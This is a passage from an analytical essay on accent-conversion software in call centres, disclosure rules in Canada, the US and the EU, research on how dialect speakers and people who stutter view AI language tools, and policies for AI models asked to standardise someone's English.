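Zhang says customer service workers often face abuse all day, and that software that reduces it can be "a huge breath of fresh air". Readers' comments below iPhone in Canada's report show some of this hostility. Several insulted Indians as a group, and one boasted of trying to anger callers he took for scammers. Another welcomed the software because it would make agents easier to understand, but added that he would never believe an agent who sounded as if he came from Saskatchewan. A few anonymous comments can't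 show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that some of the anger is about where agents are, and a new accent won't remove that anger once customers know such software exists.

The software could also replace accent training. The interview in Contact Center Pipeline contrasts it with months of coaching and pressure on agents to change how they speak. Babel and Cardoso say that such training, along with rules about names and accents, can cause agents anxiety and stress. On this point their evidence favours the software over training, because agents can speak normally at work.

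The two linguists nevertheless call Telus's use of the software "demeaning, manipulative and wrong". They ask readers to imagine glasses that change the skin colour of everyone the wearer sees, and argue that altering an accent is the same kind of discrimination. The analogy works well if the customer could already understand the agent and simply preferred an American voice, but less well if the customer couldn't make out the reference number, because skin colour doesn't make speech harder to understand.

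Babel and Cardoso reply that if other people understand an accent easily, the difficulty is probably "a me problem" for the listener. It seems right that the listener should make the effort in the long run, but the customer still needs the reference number today.

Their other main argument is that people understand each other by building common ground, and that misleading customers about who they are talking to removes some of it. A customer who believes the agent is in Toronto may mention a snowstorm or a public holiday and expect the agent to know about it. They also predict that the software could lead some customers to treat agents worse, based on agents' experience with accents that seemed fake. A trial could test this by recording complaints and abuse.

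Maura Grossman, a research professor at the University of Waterloo, told Global News that it can be very hard to get help from someone you can't understand, but asked whether companies would also convert an Australian or British accent. If not, she said, the practice "sounds rather discriminatory". A company could address her concern by measuring which agents customers misunderstand and offering the software only to those agents, wherever they come from.

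Zhou Koval thinks the software might shield anxious agents, but objects that it perpetuates the idea of a neutral accent and does nothing to reduce bias. The Sanas interview includes the concession that accent translation "isn't a cure for bias". It is still disputed whether the software makes bias worse by depriving customers of practice at understanding different accents. No company has measured this.

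If the software lets companies use more locations, someone in a provincial Indian town who would have failed a voice test could get a job, and someone in Winnipeg could lose one. The unions at the hearing spoke for Canadian workers, and none of the witnesses represented agents in India or the Philippines. Moving a job from a richer country to a poorer one is not obviously unjust, but hiding the move stops customers who object from taking their business elsewhere.

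### Consent when the employer chooses the tool

Zhang says he favours letting agents opt out, but acknowledges that some clients prefer to use the software for everyone. Zhou Koval thinks each agent should decide. She says some agents see their accent as part of their heritage, while others feel more confident with it masked.

A contract clause on accent conversion is weak evidence that an agent consents to it when every other employer's contract has the same clause. An employer could reply that agents already accept a script, a headset and a shift pattern when they take the job. But agents who dislike an employer's conditions can look for work elsewhere, and that becomes harder if most large outsourcing companies adopt accent conversion.

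For their choice to be meaningful, agents would need to hear recordings of their converted voice before deciding, and be able to switch the software off during a call. Zhang says they can't choose a different voice profile, so they can only choose between their own accent and the one the software supplies. They should also know whether their speech is processed on their laptop, as with Sanas, or sent to a cloud service, as with Tomato.ai.

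Managers would also have to avoid punishing agents who decline accent conversion, which is difficult in a closely monitored workplace. Leblanc testified that AI examines every word of his members' calls and can calculate what percentage end in a sale. If conversion does shorten calls, agents who decline it will look slower unless the employer sets separate targets for them.

A union could negotiate such terms, but it has to know about the software first. Nathalie Blais of the Canadian Union of Public Employees told the committee that Canada's labour code covers technological change, but that the provision dates from when employers knocked a hole in a factory wall to bring in a machine. Now the software is often running before the union hears of it. The Canadian code would also do little for agents working in other countries, such as those in Manila.

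### What companies have to tell callers

A company could tell customers that the agent is abroad, or that software is changing the agent's accent. Disclosing the agent's location would address the unions' complaint about hidden offshoring, but addressing Babel and Cardoso's complaint about misrepresented identity would require both disclosures. Disclosing the software could defeat its purpose, because a customer who is prejudiced against Indian accents would learn that the agent has one.

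Zhou Koval suggests a message about "voice processing", like the familiar warning that a company may record the call. Telus has promised clearer messages about its AI tools, including those that improve "voice clarity and transmission quality". Such vague wording could also describe noise cancellation, so customers might still not realise that the agent's accent had changed.

In Canada, the demand for mandatory disclosure began with the unions. When Global News covered the dispute in May 2026, the government had not yet released its national AI strategy, and it was unclear whether the strategy would require companies to disclose altered voices. Even if it did, the requirement would not be binding without a law. Canada's Competition Act already forbids companies from promoting their business with materially misleading claims, but a court would have to decide whether an accent counts as a claim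 about where someone is.

US Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* that July. The bill would require agents abroad to state their location at the start of a call and offer to transfer the customer to someone in the United States. It makes an exception when a customer phones a company and "knows or reasonably should know" that the agent is abroad. Accent conversion might make that exception harder to use, since it removes one of the customer's clues to the agent's location.

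The bill would also require a company that uses AI in customer service to announce that "a nonhuman, artificial intelligence or machine is being used". This might cover accent conversion if read literally, but the announcement would make customers think they were talking to a machine. Gallego seems to have had chatbots in mind, since he described the rule in a statement from the Office of Senator Jim Justice (2025) as telling people when they are talking to "an AI bot". The bill was still awaiting action in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to the tracker WTFVote, and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027. An Illinois bill, which Steptoe (2026) lists as introduced, would require disclosure of certain uses of AI to communicate with consumers.

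The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms companies, proposed its own rules in March 2026. *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026) would require phone, cable and related internet providers to tell customers at the start of a call that it was being handled abroad, and to transfer them to the United States on request. The FCC also asked whether to cap the share of calls that foreign centres handle, perhaps at 30 per cent. It said it was not seeking comment on regulating AI specifically, and it appears not to have issued final rules.

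The same proposal would require foreign agents to be proficient in written and spoken "American Standard English". The FCC defines this as the formal English of universities and business, which concerns grammar and vocabulary more than accent. But it also lists "regional pronunciations" among the things that make foreign agents hard to understand. If a proficiency test penalised an Indian accent, companies would have a new reason to buy conversion software, although the software would not make the agent more proficient. The rules could make offshoring more visible and put more pressure on agents to sound American.

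The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering the technology itself. Article 50 requires developers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. It exempts systems that perform an "assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. A vendor could argue that its software only assists the speaker and leaves every word unchanged. A regulator could answer that making the agent's voice sound noticeably different substantially alters the audio. The second reading seems more natural, but the wording allows the first. The Act set these duties to start in August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed giving systems already on sale more time to comply with the marking rule.

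A customer would learn nothing from a machine-readable mark during a phone call. Article 50 separately requires companies to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines partly as audio that resembles an existing person and would falsely appear authentic. A converted voice resembles a real person, the agent, but it is debatable whether it falsely appears authentic when the agent is really speaking those words. The Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system probably doesn't apply, because the customer is talking to a human.

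These European rules mainly protect the person who hears altered audio. When Krisp's customer-side product changes a customer's voice, that person is the agent, who presumably knows about the software. The customer may not know about it. The man in Glasgow would probably have to rely on data-protection law, which generally requires companies to tell people how they use their personal data.

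## What affected people say they want

The public dispute over accent software included little from the agents themselves, but researchers have asked other people about AI and language, including speakers of less common accents, Black Americans and people who stutter. People within each group disagree, and many want different things at work than they do among friends.

### Accents in synthetic voices

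In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) studied Speechify and ElevenLabs, two services that read text aloud in ready-made voices and can clone a user's voice. They interviewed 26 English speakers with American, British, Australian, Indian or African accents, and ran two online surveys of 250 people each.

In the first survey, people guessed the accents of ready-made voices, not knowing that the services had labelled every voice they heard with their own accent. Americans' guesses almost always matched the label. Indians' guesses matched it 67 per cent of the time for Speechify's voices and 12 per cent for ElevenLabs', and no Australian thought ElevenLabs' Australian voices sounded Australian.

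In the interviews, many people without American or British accents felt left out. One Indian participant used a voice assistant's default voice because the only Indian one felt like mockery. A company that counted how often people chose the Indian voice might wrongly conclude that Indians didn't want one.

Participants then heard clones of their own voices. Most thought ElevenLabs had copied them better, while several said Speechify had neutralised their accent or given them the wrong one. But five people who could imagine using a clone for something like a presentation found the Speechify version aspirational because it sounded polished and clear and had less of their accent. An Australian was delighted that the ElevenLabs clone had kept the flaws in the original recording.

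In about half the responses, people preferred a robotic clone to a faithful copy because listeners could tell it wasn't a person.

### Changing one's voice for a machine

In a quiet room, one of the Indian interviewees asked a voice assistant to set a timer, and it searched the web instead. It set the timer only after the participant switched to an American accent. The participant wondered whether it would be quicker to use an app. Another participant, with an African accent, had given up on a voice assistant after repeated failures.

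*Rejected Dialects* (2025) cites interview studies in which some speakers of African American English felt frustrated and out of place because they had to switch to mainstream English before a speech recogniser or chatbot would work well. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Christina Harrington and others in which difficulties with voice assistants made older Black adults more reluctant to use the devices to look up health information.

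*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) describes an earlier study in which 11 people who stutter kept diaries about using smart speakers for three weeks. The participants reported that the devices timed out while they were speaking and that they felt social pressure when using them.

### Black Americans on writing tools

In *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans who already used tools such as autocorrect, Grammarly and ChatGPT, and watched them write. Each participant spent three minutes typing a piece of gossip as if texting a best friend, then discussed the corrections Google Docs suggested. A researcher then asked ChatGPT to continue the story in the same tone and vernacular.

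The most common complaint was that the tools did not recognise ordinary words and names. One woman expected autocorrect to turn "fleek", as in "on fleek" (perfect), into "flake". A man said Word marked his middle name as a spelling mistake. Several people found the red underlining hurtful, and one said it made her self-conscious about words she knew she had spelled correctly.

A name has no standard version, so correcting it doesn't help anyone. Recognising more names would remove much of this annoyance without affecting people who want their grammar corrected.

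Many of the same participants valued polished writing at work and used AI to make their emails sound professional. One thought it could help applicants get a first chance with an employer. Another said that after using Grammarly "you sound like an American person, or like a Caucasian person". She did not equate American with Caucasian, but said that some people did. She could want the benefit of sounding that way while objecting to the reason it is a benefit.

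One man worried that children would come to think there was only one correct way to speak. An adult's satisfaction with a polished email doesn't address his concern, which was about what everyone else learns from the tools.

### Being understood and being imitated

Many of the people Basoah and colleagues interviewed wanted ChatGPT to understand African American English but found it odd when it imitated the dialect. A woman from Glasgow may feel much the same if her colleagues in London start answering her in a Glaswegian accent. ChatGPT's attempt to continue the interviewees' gossip made some of them uncomfortable. One woman gave it an "A for effort", while another found the imitation "almost disrespectful" and compared it to the way Black characters spoke in films from the 1970s.

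That participant's objections help explain why understanding a dialect is different from imitating it. To understand a phrase, a chatbot only has to work out what the user means. When it answers in the same dialect, it also guesses who the user is and speaks as though it belonged to their community. She said she used this language with her own community and couldn't identify with ChatGPT in that way. A poor imitation can also seem to mock the user.

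Two men disagreed, saying they thought a chatbot that could converse in African American English would be more inclusive. Even the woman who disliked the imitation thought AI should perhaps reply in the dialect sometimes, as long as it avoided stereotypes.

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested such reactions in a larger experiment with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 users of queer slang, the vocabulary of LGBTQ and drag communities. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An AI assistant offered answers in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own dialect or slang for the other. Participants could accept each answer or rely on their memory.

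The table shows which version did better and by how many standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small.

| Measure | Speakers of African American English | Users of queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the assistant's answers | Standard, by 0.12 | No clear difference |
| Trust | Standard, by 0.19 | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Standard, by 0.20 | No clear difference |
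| Less frustration | Standard, by 0.21 | Standard, by 0.25 |
| Sense of a social presence | No clear difference | Slang, by 0.23 |
| Overall preference | Standard, by 0.44 | No clear difference |

The comments were more divided than the averages. One user of queer slang wrote "I enjoy being called diva!", while another thought the assistant was mocking LGBT people. Some speakers of African American English said the assistant sounded like them. Others called it unnatural, and one said it sounded as if it didn't know "how to speak proper English". That comment repeats a common prejudice against the dialect, so people who prefer the standard version aren't always trying to protect the dialect from imitation.

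These averages exclude anyone who didn't think the assistant had managed to use the dialect or slang, including about 100 of the 498 speakers of African American English. Those people might have liked the imitation even less. But the assistant's replies were stock phrases that GPT-4 had written in advance, and a question about a watch gives people little reason to want slang. The same people might feel differently about a chatbot they talk to every evening.

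Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which English a model should use in situations such as completing an email or text message, or answering a customer. They could choose always mainstream English, always African American English, automatically matching the user, letting the user switch, or no preference. Most chose mainstream English or letting the user switch. Respondents favoured mainstream English for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages.

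People's wish for a switch suggests that they would rather choose a setting themselves than have software guess it from the way they write. It doesn't show which setting they would use.

Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans rate passages in which real people or AI models continued an interview or a social media post. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the real interview answers scored 0.18 for containing features of African American English, while GPT-4o mini's scored 1.18. The researchers concluded that the models' dialect was about as authentic as that in the transcripts. But a caricature also uses more dialect than real speakers do, and the researchers acknowledge that some speakers might find the models' use of it excessive.

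On average, raters did not find most of the AI passages mocking. They found Llama 3's continuations of social media posts slightly mocking, with a score of 0.14, compared with −0.79 for the real posts. One rater strongly agreed that a passage by another model, Mixtral, was mocking. The passage spelled "my grades" as "mah grades" and "to" as "tuh". Those spellings change how the speech looks on the page but add none of the dialect's grammar.

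People may react differently to a chatbot's voice than to its text. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that wrote in African American English did no better than standard ones, even among speakers of the dialect, but people preferred an African American voice in spoken conversations. A familiar accent can make a chatbot pleasant to listen to even if it doesn't use slang. However, the participants judged recordings of a chatbot talking to someone else, and they might have felt differently talking to it themselves.

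### People who stutter

People who stutter may repeat sounds, stretch them, or get stuck before a word. Many voice assistants treat a long enough silence as the end of a request, so they can cut off someone who is stuck. In a survey of 61 people who stutter, *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* found that they wanted to use speech recognition but that it often cut them off or misunderstood them.

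Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech therapists for *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*. About 42 per cent of the people who stutter did not use voice-based AI. Those who used it complained that assistants stopped listening during blocks, repetitions and long pauses.

People who stutter generally preferred a transcript that left out the stutter to one that recorded every repetition. The therapists wanted the repetitions kept because they use them to assess patients. People who stutter wanted both accommodation, in software that waits for them to finish, and normalisation, in a smooth transcript.

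This need not conflict with the complaints about autocorrect. A repeated syllable is usually not part of what the speaker meant to say, so removing it is closer to transcribing the message than rewriting it. But "she happy" may be exactly what a speaker of African American English meant to say, so changing it is closer to rewriting.

*Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) describes interviews with four people who reviewed transcripts of their own speech. One valued a word-for-word transcript because stuttering was part of her identity. Another recalled a job interview in which her stutter had been mistaken for incompetence, and wished she had an accurate record to defend herself with. *Cripping AI* (2026) treats stuttering as part of the diversity of human speech and warns against understanding it only in medical terms.

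The four also wanted different transcripts in different settings. When they talked to a smart speaker, dictated a text message or spoke to family, they cared mainly about getting the content across. With strangers, some wanted the stutter shown so the listener would know what was happening.

One transcript can provide both a smooth version and a full one. The researchers put the repeated sounds in brackets, as in "[pr-pr-pr-]prepare". Software can then delete everything in brackets for the smooth version, or remove only the bracket marks for the full one. It can't recover the full version if the speech recogniser left out the repetitions.

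### Software that removes the stutter

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STEAMROLLER*, built a system that removes the stutter from the audio of a person's speech. It transcribes the speech, uses several AI agents to repair the text, and reads the result aloud in a clone of the speaker's voice. They first interviewed 16 people who stutter. Two-thirds said stuttering made them harder to understand, especially at work, and two-thirds wanted instant correction in formal settings such as presentations, phone calls and job interviews.

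Twenty-three people who stutter then tried the system, including in a seven-to-ten-minute conversation with a researcher. They rated its overall effectiveness 4.22 out of 5, and one said it helped them speak more fluently and be better understood. For people like this participant, normalisation can be a relief from the strain of speaking and from other people's reactions.

But participants rated the cloned voice only 3.4 out of 5 for resembling their own, and seven thought it lacked warmth. The system took nearly four seconds to process a passage of 50 to 100 words. Most accepted this delay for longer speeches, but two thought it might disrupt casual conversation.

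These are the developers' own results from a short trial, and some participants may not have answered every question. The score for willingness to recommend the system, 23.53, is the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics. That score could come from 17 responses but not from 23.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that removing repetitions can also remove emphasis or deliberate hesitation. They consider this a reasonable trade-off because listeners usually can't tell a deliberate repetition from a stutter. People who stutter may be better at telling them apart. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* compares paid workers' labels for short recordings with labels from two researchers who stutter. The workers heard a stretched sound in 288 clips where the researchers heard no stutter of that kind, and missed 35 that the researchers did hear. One researcher explained that a long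 "um" may only mean the speaker is thinking. Software trained on the workers' labels could remove pauses the speaker intended.

### Help with tone and with a second language

An autistic person may want to know how a message will come across before sending it. In *"It's the Only Thing I Can Trust"* (2024), Jang, Moharana and colleagues had 11 autistic adults ask a GPT-4 chatbot and a disguised human helper about social difficulties at work. The participants strongly preferred the chatbot, but a coach who supports autistic jobseekers thought some of its advice was questionable.

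The study was about advice, and people who want advice may not want a tool that softens every email. If a chatbot explains that a colleague might read a message as angry, the writer can still send it unchanged. The colleague could also ask a chatbot whether a blunt email was meant to be rude, which would move some of the work to the reader.

One of the few first-hand accounts of second-language writers' experiences comes from a woman interviewed by Basoah and colleagues. She said her parents, who had learned English as a second language, often dictated their messages. When the software transcribed their accented speech incorrectly, it underlined the mistake and suggested another wording, which they could accept or reject. She thought AI tools had helped her parents build relationships with the companies they bought from.

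This is thin evidence of what second-language writers want in general, but it shows one advantage of suggestions over automatic rewriting. Her parents could reject a wording that wasn't what they meant. Catching such a wording is harder when the whole page has been rewritten, particularly for someone unsure of the language. Claude Haiku reversed a student's reason while correcting an essay's grammar. A fluent reader could spot the change, but a writer who had asked for help with English might not. Such writers could also lose an insider's way of describing their own food and festivals, as the Indian participants in the autocomplete experiment did.

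### What stated preferences can settle

A few interviews are enough to disprove a claim about everyone. Four people who stutter can show that no single kind of transcript suits all of them, and one person who finds a voice clone with a weaker accent aspirational shows that not everyone considers it an insult. Interviews can also reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, such as the effect of underlining someone's name.

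They are much worse at showing how common a view is. If one in ten Black Americans held a particular opinion, a random sample of 13 would have about a 25 per cent chance of including none of them. The 13 people in the writing study were not a random sample. The researchers recruited them partly through the lead researcher's social media accounts and group chats, and most had university degrees.

Even a random sample of 40 people who stutter would only narrow the share who avoid voice AI to between about 27 and 57 per cent. Toyin and colleagues recruited their respondents through speech therapists, who may know more people who want to become fluent than people who are content to stutter openly.

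What people say they want also depends on the penalties they already face. *Fluent* (2021), which describes a writing tool for people who want to hide a stutter, cites a study in which 69.5 per cent of people who stutter aimed not to stutter, rather than to stutter openly. It also reports that 85 per cent of employers thought stuttering made a person less employable. Some people would probably want to be fluent even if no employer cared, because a block can be exhausting. Others may only want to avoid being turned down for jobs. The 69.5 per cent figure doesn't distinguish between these motives, which is the usual difficulty with adaptive preferences.

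Researchers could learn more by asking two questions about each setting. For a job interview, they might ask whether a person would use the software, then whether they would still use it if the interviewer understood every word and thought no less of them. People are not very good at predicting how they would feel in situations they have never experienced, so a better test would let them use the software for a few weeks, both with strangers and with friends who already know how they speak, and would record when they turned it off.

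## How an AI model should treat requests to sound or write more standard

A call-centre agent who dislikes accent conversion can turn it off if the employer allows it, but someone who pastes a letter into a chatbot can control the result only through the wording of the request. "Fix my grammar" doesn't specify which grammar to apply, how much to change or who will read the letter. The model's training determines how it fills those gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published behaviour specifications, which state how their models should act.

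### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to improve the flow of an essay. The user probably doesn't want radical changes, so editing the content would be taking the request too liberally. Claude can also take a request too literally, for example by offering only one word to someone who asks for "a word that means happy" but may want several to choose from.

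Anthropic also wants Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life. Claude can voice a concern but should then do the work the way the user wants. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which depends partly on whether they want to learn. The nurse from Kerala may only want the letter finished. A student who says he wants to improve his English should get something closer to the explicit teaching Delpit favoured.

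By default, Claude replies in the user's language, though an operator (the business that deploys the model in a product) can stop users from changing the language. This default works well for Portuguese or Hindi, but it is less clear how to apply it to a dialect, since many speakers of African American English want a chatbot to understand the dialect without imitating it.

In the constitution, Anthropic also suggests that, because Claude usually can't verify who sent a message, it imagine everyone who might plausibly send it and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. Anthropic also worries that AI could homogenise people's views. Although that worry is about opinions, giving millions of letters the same tone raises a similar one.

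OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new structure based on five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed rules on style. Style should now depend more on what users prefer, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

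Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the rewritten Model Spec added a default of following relevant social norms. For a job application in Britain or the United States, the norm is standard English. If an applicant hasn't stated a preference, the model could therefore have one reason to keep the applicant's usual style and another to replace it with standard English.

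OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the rewrite, explains that implicit cues can change a model's default tone and style, but that its defaults of truthfulness and objectivity should change only if someone explicitly asks. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this distinction essentially unchanged in October. A draft in Nigerian English could therefore count as a cue to keep it in Nigerian English.

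Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's warning against both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret. The model can mention that risk, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made.

None of these principles settles which English counts as correct. A model could respect a writer's choices, edit lightly and still treat every Nigerian usage as a mistake.

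### Pluralistic and two-way alignment

Researchers have proposed broader frameworks for serving people who want different things. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways a model could do this:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers. Asked whether a phrase is correct, it would explain that Nigerian readers accept it and British readers may not know it.
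- A steerable model adopts a particular perspective or style on request. It could edit the same letter for readers in Lagos or in Leeds.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives answers that vary as much as a population's do. If 70 per cent of some group say "flat" and 30 per cent say "apartment", its answers would show roughly the same split over many conversations.

Steerability is the most useful of these for editing one person's letter, because the nurse needs one finished version. But even a perfectly steerable model could make everyone's writing more alike if most people never changed its default. The third kind of pluralism would address that problem, but Sorensen and colleagues warned that standard alignment training may reduce this pluralism.

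Hua Shen and colleagues proposed "bidirectional" alignment in a 2024 review of more than 400 papers. The first direction is fitting AI to people, and the second is helping people understand AI, evaluate it critically and adjust to it. The second would include teaching the nurse to check whether a chatbot has altered her facts. It doesn't mean asking people to change their accents, which would be a much less reasonable request.

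Pluralism also raises the question of who writes the principles. In a 2024 experiment, Huang and colleagues collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and used them to train a model. It showed less bias on several measures than a model trained on principles written by researchers. But Americans are poorly placed to decide what counts as a mistake in how people in Lagos speak or write.

### Testing Claude for a culture

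In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested whose values Claude's answers resemble. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, five times each. Pourdavood chose questions on which countries disagree strongly. The model also responded to 55 requests for advice on the same issues, including one from a parent whose son had just come out as gay.

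Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the average answers in Germany (0.86), followed by the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya had the lowest correlation, at 0.28. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of all 90 countries.

This last result is less remarkable than it sounds because it compares a single respondent with national averages. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude chose 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Many individuals also choose 10, but a country could average 10 only if every respondent did.

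Pourdavood added a sentence to requests for advice saying that the user was writing from one of 12 countries, including Sweden, Japan and Nigeria. This changed the position behind Claude's advice by an average of only 0.11 standard deviations. The position changed in only 138 of the 545 comparisons with a country's survey answers, and 83 of those changes were towards that country's values. Claude explicitly deferred to the user's culture or values in only 3.5 per cent of its replies.

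The study cannot show that the constitution caused this. Anthropic published the current constitution after releasing the models in the test, and Pourdavood didn't compare Claude with a similar model trained without a constitution. Earlier training data may explain much of the pattern. It is also debatable whether advice about a gay son should depend on where the parent lives.

When a model edits someone's writing, the opinions should come from the writer. If a student in Cairo asks for help with an essay arguing that adult children should obey their parents, the model can correct the verbs without softening the argument. In the experiments on writing assistance, even grammar-only edits sometimes changed the meaning. A model with consistent views might change it in a consistent direction, though Pourdavood didn't test this.

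### Three policies and four cases

A developer could train a model to follow one of three policies:

1. Do literally what the request says.
2. Standardise by default, whatever the request says.
3. Keep the person's variety by default, change it on request, and change no more than they asked.

Four invented cases show how these differ.

- A Nigerian office worker asks for help with the grammar in "The director was not on seat when I bring the form yesterday. Kindly sign it to enable us finish this week."
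- The nurse asks to sound native in a letter that includes "I passed out of nursing college in 2016 and have assisted at over 200 births."
- A speaker of African American English asks about a landlord: "I been paid the deposit. Can he still put me out?"
- An employer's system tells the model to correct errors in staff emails. An employee in India writes "The parts has arrived. Kindly revert by Friday."

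| Case | Literal | Standardise by default | Keep by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian draft | Changes "bring" to "brought", and may add "to" before "finish" | Also replaces "not on seat" with "out of the office" | Changes "bring" to "brought", and notes phrases that readers abroad may not know |
| Nurse's letter | Rewrites it in native English, perhaps American | Rewrites it, and may make the tone and content more conventional too | Rewrites it in British English for the Leeds hospital, and leaves her facts alone |
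| Landlord question | Answers it | Rephrases the question in standard English, then answers | Answers it, and checks the meaning if unsure |
| Staff email | Changes "has" to "have" | Also changes "Kindly revert" to "Please reply" | Changes "has" to "have" |

In the Nigerian draft, "not on seat" means out of the office, which a Nigerian reader would understand immediately. "Bring" is a mistake in both Nigerian Standard English and British English. "Enable us finish" is harder to judge because leaving out "to" after "enable" is common in Nigeria, but British and American grammars require it. Nigerian editors might disagree about whether to correct it.

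The literal policy doesn't settle how to treat that phrase, because the writer asked for correct grammar without specifying whose. A model trained mainly on American and British text will probably add the "to", so a literal policy can lead to standardisation that nobody chose. GPT-4 went further than this when it rewrote Nigerian news texts.

The third policy works best here, provided the model mentions anything that might confuse readers elsewhere. The worker, who knows whether the form is going to an office in Abuja or Geneva, can then decide what to change.

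In Indian English, the phrase "pass out of college" in the nurse's letter means to graduate, but a recruiter in Leeds may read it as fainting. She asked to sound native, so the model should change the phrase under any of the three policies. Even a model that keeps a person's language variety by default should change it when clearly asked.

Suppose a woman asks an AI model to make her letter to a Yorkshire hospital sound native. The model should change her English without changing the experience she describes. It should not turn "assisted at over 200 births" into "managed over 200 births", even if that sounds better. It should also infer from the hospital's address that she needs British English, since a letter in fluent American English would fit her instruction but might still seem foreign in Yorkshire.

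In African American English, a stressed *been* can mean that something happened long ago, so a tenant who uses it in a question about their landlord may be saying that they paid the deposit some time ago. Someone who doesn't know this might think the tenant got the deposit back. The model needs to understand the dialect to answer the right question, and rewriting the question in standard English first could build the mistake into the new version.

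To accommodate a tenant who writes in dialect about a threat of eviction, the model mostly needs to understand the question. It doesn't need to reply in dialect, and correcting the tenant's grammar would distract from the threat. If the meaning is unclear, the model can ask, "Did you pay him the deposit, or did he return it to you?", as it might ask a tenant whose standard English was ambiguous.

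**The staff email.** In Indian business English, "revert" means "reply". The employer asked only for corrections, so changing the word goes beyond the instruction. If the employer had asked for every email to be in American English, Claude would probably comply. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow an operator's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, and to need more context the more harmful the instruction could be. Keeping emails to American customers consistent is an obvious business reason.

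An employee who types into the tool is a user, and Claude should give weight to what users want. If the system instead collects emails and rewrites them automatically, the employee isn't giving Claude instructions. Askell and colleagues still want Claude to consider that employee's interests, but Claude can't ask whether they mind. As with accent conversion in call centres, the employer has most of the responsibility for consent.

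There are still limits on what the employer can ask. Replacing "Kindly revert" with "Please reply" changes the style, but adding "Greetings from our Dallas office" to an email from Pune would be a lie. The employer should also let staff see the edited version before it goes out, because their names are on it and they will have to answer for any mistakes.

### Would a comment on the norm be moralising?

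The third policy could produce a model that lectures people. The nurse might ask for a native-sounding letter and first get three sentences about linguistic prejudice, which she has probably experienced more than the model's developers have.

Both companies discourage this kind of reply. Askell and colleagues write that people generally see paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should mention that the industry is heavily regulated and write the plan, without first asking the user to justify the business. It has even less reason to moralise before helping with a cover letter.

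The reply should include information that helps the person decide. For example, the model can tell the nurse that British readers may think "passed out" means fainted. It should usually leave out comments like "You shouldn't have to sound native", which express someone else's opinion of the hospital.

Little argued that surgeons who serve a suspect norm should also speak out against it. That duty suits an AI developer better than a model helping with a job application. Anthropic or OpenAI could publish figures on how its models treat Indian and Nigerian English, or warn employers who use them to screen letters. Neither would take any of the nurse's time. But if she asks whether she needs to sound native to get the job, the model should answer honestly, and say that some recruiters are prejudiced but others may accept clear Indian English.

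### Does keeping someone's variety cost them?

Making someone's writing more standard can help them. In the résumé experiment, jobseekers who had a correction tool were more likely to be hired. If the nurse had asked only for her grammar to be fixed, a model that left "passed out of nursing college" in the letter without mentioning it would have done her a disservice.

An AI model can use Anthropic's idea of choosing a policy for everyone who might send a given message. Suppose 100 people send drafts in Nigerian English and write only "fix my grammar". Sixty are writing to readers in Nigeria and want their usage left alone, while 40 are writing to readers abroad and want it changed. Standardising every draft would give 60 people the wrong version, compared with 40 if the model kept the Nigerian usage.

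Now suppose the model adds a one-line note about the doubtful phrases, and three-quarters of the people with the wrong version read it and ask for the other. Standardising then leaves 15 people with the wrong version, and keeping the phrases leaves 10. If the original split had been reversed, standardising would have done slightly better. In either case, the note helps more people than the choice of default does.

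The errors may also differ in seriousness. An unnecessary edit to an office memo is a small annoyance, but an unfamiliar phrase in a job application could keep someone from getting an interview. So when the draft is obviously an application to a foreign employer, the model should point out every phrase the employer might misread, even if the request mentioned only grammar.

When the audience is unknown, the model still has a reason to keep the writer's words. A writer can easily find a phrase the model has flagged, but may not notice one it has removed. Listing every change would help, but few people read a list of 40.

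### Can a model tell which variety someone is using?

A model often can't determine from wording alone which variety of English someone speaks or whether they made a mistake. "Kindly" is common in India, Nigeria and the Philippines, and "he go to work" could come from a dialect speaker, a learner or someone typing quickly. Leaving a learner's mistake uncorrected out of respect for a dialect they don't speak would be unhelpful and condescending.

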